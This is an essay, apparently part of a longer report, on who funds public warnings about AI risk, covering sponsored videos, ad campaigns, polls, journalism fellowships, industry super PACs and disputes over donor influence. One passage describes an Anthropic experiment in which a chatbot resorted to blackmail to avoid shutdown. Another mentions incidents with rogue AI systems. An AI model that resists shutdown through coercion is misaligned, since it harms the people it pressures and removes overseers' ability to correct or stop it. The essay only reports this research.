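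Even this comparison treats the groups as more separate than they are. ControlAI credits its Canadian work with prompting parliamentary hearings on AI, where Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified. MIRI listed his testimony to a Canadian committee among its recent activities when it asked for donations. ControlAI may well have brought about the hearings, and the book may have made Bourgon a more attractive witness. But a donor who added up the two groups' achievements could easily count the same hearing twice.

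## Paid media and the dispute over bought public concern

ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and early 2026. One video that the group paid for on another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures come from an April 2026 Washington Post report, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). They help explain why groups without an audience of their own started paying to reach other channels' viewers. Critics conclude from the same spending that a few rich people bought the public's fear of AI.

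### What the money bought

| Product | Payer | Known cost | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored videos | ControlAI | Not published | 3.4 million views for two videos | Superintelligence could kill everyone |
| Support for creators | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned | Followers of 30 funded projects | AI safety, broadly defined |
| "Protect What's Human" advertising | Future of Life Institute | $8 million | Voters in key US states | AI harms families, so regulate it |
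| AI Policy Institute polls | Tallinn, among others | About $1.6 million awarded in 2025 | Journalists and legislators | Voters want AI to slow down |
| Tarbell Center fellowships | Future of Life Institute, among others | $7,600 a story, by a critic's figure | Readers of large news outlets | Up to the reporter and the newsroom |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Not published | The press and the public | Prohibit superintelligence |

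At the average YouTube price in ControlAI's fundraising plan, 3.4 million views would cost about $31,000. This is a low estimate, since a famous channel probably charges more to feature a sponsor's subject.

Despite the sponsorship, Hank Green, who makes SciShow, told the Post that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other view seriously. His personal channel has featured unsponsored interviews with a co-author of MIRI's book and with critics of AI hype.

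The Future of Life Institute's support for creators is also looser than "sponsorship" suggests. Some videos backed by safety groups cover how fast AI is improving or odd behavior in existing systems, and don't mention extinction. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for creators in Berkeley, had a similar rule that required about a dozen fellows to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, including its effects on jobs.

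The $8 million campaign was the institute's largest known purchase of this kind and exceeded its entire marketing spending in 2025. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), the advertisements included a mother talking about her child's suicide. People First, a public relations firm, also looked for construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to speak on camera. Judging by Huxiu's description, viewers would come away wanting AI companies regulated but might never hear of a pause.

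Polls reach fewer people directly, but reporters and congressional staff quote them. In the AI Policy Institute's first poll, conducted by YouGov in August 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The institute wants regulation and chooses its own questions, so some suspicion of its numbers is reasonable until a neutral pollster finds something similar.

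The Tarbell Center pays reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms for up to two years. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile account from dossier.today, lists placements at Bloomberg, NBC News, The Guardian and others. Any salaried reporter who writes slowly costs a lot per story, whatever the stories contain, so the price in the title doesn't show that donors are buying articles. A better reason for concern is that a donor who never sees a draft can still change coverage by paying for reporters who already think the subject matters, and readers may not notice who funded the extra reporting.

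The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, a single sentence of 30 words, probably cost the least of any item in the table relative to the attention it got. The press covered it because the signers ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon. With its budget, the institute would have struggled to pay people like that to sign. One signer, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, did have a financial tie through a grant to his production company, but that grant doesn't explain why Hinton or Bannon signed.

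### Three messages and their budgets

If money decided which messages spread, the best-funded one should have gone furthest. At first glance it did.

| Message | Money behind it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | $1.25 million for PauseAI from 2023 to 2025 and one year of PauseAI US | More than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter; about 300 people at the largest march |
| Ban superintelligence | Roughly $8 million to $10 million in 2025 for MIRI and ControlAI together, plus the institute's statement | A bestseller, some 200 million ad impressions, more than 125 British politicians behind a milder text |
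| Keep AI "pro-human" | $8 million for one advertising campaign, plus grants and staff | More than a million signatures and about 40 organizations |

(The ControlAI part of the second row is a guess from its staff numbers and advertising.)

The timing of the funding does not fit the claim that money bought public concern. The call for a pause had its largest audience in March 2023, when there was almost no money behind it. The Future of Life Institute spent less than $1 million on marketing in all of 2023. Its open letter benefited instead from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 eight days earlier. PauseAI received most of its money in 2025, and the march of 300 people came after that.

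The message's wording also affects its support, independently of the budget. Almost anyone can agree to keep AI pro-human. A teachers' union can sign a statement saying so without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction, and a funder that wants a broad coalition will pay to promote wording that unions can sign. Funders may therefore have chosen the message because it already appealed to people, as much as their spending created that appeal.

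The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Common Cause and Public Citizen. At least two other endorsers, PauseAI and the religious initiative Organized Intelligence, have received grants from the Future of Life Institute. Anthony Aguirre of the institute and the businessman Frank McCourt are among the co-founders of the related Pro-Human AI Coalition. The coalition plans campaigns built on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action", wording that implies people are already concerned.

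The big shift in public concern about AI came before most of the spending on paid media. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 50 percent in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's marketing budget grew sixfold between 2023 and 2025, while that share barely changed. Advertising could still have affected how strongly people feel, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

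Wiblin (2026) also finds the gap in intensity. He writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Paid media has more room to make a difference here, because people who are vaguely worried have no particular policy in mind and campaigners can supply one. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. It is hard to imagine a candidate choosing those words in 2022, and groups like ControlAI and MIRI repeated them in the years between.

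But El-Sayed was also speaking after several months of incidents with rogue AI systems, and Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attribute much of the backlash against the industry to them. A single speech isn't enough evidence to separate the two influences.

Creators' own choices can also matter more than sponsorship. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it got 10 million views, about three times as many as ControlAI's two paid successes combined. The video is also an example of what bothers critics. Huxiu complains that the researchers deliberately closed off the model's legitimate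 options, and that headlines and short videos tend to leave this out.

### The charge against the donors

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of the accusation in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his argument that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists had spent $1 billion to make Americans distrust AI. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of organizations to a small circle of donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

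A month before, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately accused certain safety advocates of acting in their own interest or on behalf of hidden billionaires. Groups that spoke to Zeff (2025) for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* saw the accusations as an attempt to intimidate them.

Sacks's evidence is weak. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. The same percentages appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which also gives 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Dutch opinion was therefore close to American opinion, even though American donors did not spend $1 billion on campaigns in the Netherlands and PauseAI, which started in Utrecht, had a budget that would barely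 pay for a billboard campaign.

A much better case against the donors would be that the same few people pay for the research that produces alarming results, some of the reporters who write about those results, the pollster who asks voters about them, and the advocates who take the poll to Congress. These groups look independent to outsiders, so a legislator who hears the same warning from all four treats it as four pieces of evidence when it is closer to one. This could happen without anyone lying or being brainwashed, because people who doubt the risk have fewer paid jobs in which to say so.

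Much of this is true. Tallinn, for example, has backed both the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, and the field would be smaller without its rich donors. But the fact that donors made these voices louder doesn't show that they created the public's worry, which is what Sacks was claiming.

Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, also alleges a motive. By his figures, which nobody seems to have checked, the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz put into Good Ventures grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures money supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and other grantees who warn about AI. Bass concludes that Anthropic's success funds more warnings, which make Anthropic's careful image more valuable.

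Bass's argument fits evaluators better than it fits campaigns for a pause or a ban, because either would hurt Anthropic's business. A defender of Bass could point to Open Philanthropy's refusals, but Moskovitz's later gifts to MIRI and PauseAI are hard to explain as an attempt to protect an investment. The biggest advertising campaign came from the Future of Life Institute, which got its money from Buterin.

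The replies to Sacks varied in quality. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and saw enormous benefits in the technology, which did not answer him. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, gave a better reply, saying that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, which suggests that any effort by donors to buy fear of extinction had little success.

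In 2026, donors are also paying for messages about children and jobs, as the $8 million campaign shows. Sacks could point to this spending in reply, but it can't explain why people already had those worries in 2023.

Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has a different and possibly more serious objection to the money. She told the Post that funding on both sides had polarized the subject, so that policymakers either embraced "AI safety" or rejected it, while AI's effects on civil rights got too little attention. Her objection would apply even if everyone involved were sincere. She doesn't oppose restraint, since her center also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

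### What $2.879 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt's totals have grown. In an old post on X, which survives in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute to two published sums, $500 million and $883 million, and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 her total was $2.879 billion, including $2.04 billion, or about 71 percent, from Coefficient Giving.

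The $665 million that Weiss-Blatt added to the total was the paper value of Buterin's tokens, not the amount the institute received for them. Between 2023 and 2025, the institute spent about $80 million, including $8.6 million on marketing and communications. That $8.6 million is about 1.3% of the $665 million.

The October figure has a similar problem, because it mixes past grants with projected ones. Money that hasn't been spent can't have contributed to public fear of AI. The projections are some evidence of how influential these donors might become, which critics can reasonably worry about, but they should be counted separately.

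Coefficient Giving's share also paid mostly for research and expertise. A grant to study the inside of a neural network counts toward the total just as a grant for a protest would.

A rough upper limit for restraint advocacy is $114 million, or about 4 percent of $2.879 billion. This includes the Future of Life Institute's whole $80 million, including its research on nuclear war; $23 million for MIRI, assuming it spent at its highest recent rate in all three years; $7 million for ControlAI, using the upper guess for its budget; and about $4 million for PauseAI, PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy together. The true share is certainly lower, because the total counts some grants twice and includes a lot of work unrelated to slowing AI.

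A Bull Moose Project report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, goes further than Weiss-Blatt. It claims that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The $37.8 billion figure is identical to Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away. If the figure comes from that estimate, the Bull Moose Project has counted future donations by people who run an AI company as money for a campaign against AI.

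### The money on the other side

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political fund, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the main donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

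Its planned spending for 2026 was $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Hashim and Irwin found that by mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, together well under half of the plan. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. The headline total therefore overstated the money available on this side too.

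Its chief opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) linked to three political committees. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* shows that most of the money raised by June came from other donors. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. If the group raised nothing else after June, Anthropic has provided about 40 percent of its money.

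Anthropic says that neither donation may be used to influence an election. This restriction has little effect, because a group that gets $40 million for public education can spend its other donors' money on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists Public First Action's priorities as more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, rules for the highest risks, and keeping state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard. None of these is restraint advocacy, since a person could support them all and still want AI development to go faster.

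The two networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Even the lower figure is probably more than MIRI and ControlAI together spend in two years. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it's not obvious what either side gained from the spending.

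In November, most of the Republicans whom either camp had backed in the closest races lost, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. These results are poor evidence of how well political spending works in general, because Leading the Future put most of its late spending into safe seats. They do count against the idea that the side with more money determines public opinion about AI, since the industry was well funded and the public still turned against it.

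The industry's allies have also paid creators. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. *The Influence Machine* describes the brief, which asked for "left-of-center" audiences and included sample scripts, one of which ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The funding was not disclosed to viewers. WIRED first reported the campaign, and The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) denounced it as deceptive. The Tech Oversight Project was not neutral, having endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration two months before.

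In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell traced tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns that one marketing firm had probably organized. Only three of the articles the campaigns promoted took a cautious view of AI. One campaign openly named Build American AI, and others were linked to a group connected with Sacks, who had accused the other side of buying opinion.

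Someone also appears to have been willing to pay for messages that support the safety campaigners' side. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn viewers that AI would destroy humanity. She said the firm had written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused. The firm would not name its client, so the offer cannot be connected to any of the donors discussed here.

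### Hendrycks and the fear of losing Anthropic's money

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding" while racing to build self-improving AI. Discussing the statement that month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, claimed that some groups would not criticize Anthropic in public because they feared losing future funding.

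The motive he describes exists, because much of the field's future money depends on the AI companies' stock market listings, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. In October Chen was asking other grantmakers what would happen to AI safety if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value. People in a field that has to plan for such a loss have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, apart from any wish to stay on good terms with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had told the Post in April that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies".

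It is harder to check whether the fear silenced anyone, because a group that kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so. The signatures give a little evidence. Max Tegmark signed, and his institute refuses Anthropic's money. Nate Soares also signed, and his organization wants to ban what Anthropic is trying to build, so he presumably expected little money from its employees. Many of the other prominent signers are senior professors. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, also notes that Guillaume Verdon signed. Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of faster AI development and needs nothing from safety donors.

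The people who signed tended to have little to lose, as Hendrycks's claim would predict. But groups that work closely with Anthropic may also have a higher opinion of the company, or may have found the statement unfair. Readers can't tell from the list whether a group didn't sign because it was afraid or because it disagreed.

Two cases count against the strongest version of the claim. Soares signed in the same year as Moskovitz's large gift to MIRI, although MIRI already had the money. Hendrycks also signed, even though his center's lobbying arm received about $4 million between 2023 and 2025 from Tallinn, who, like Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. An anonymous survey asking staff at safety groups what they think of Anthropic, and whether they would say it publicly, would cost less than one sponsored video and would test the claim much better than counting signatures.
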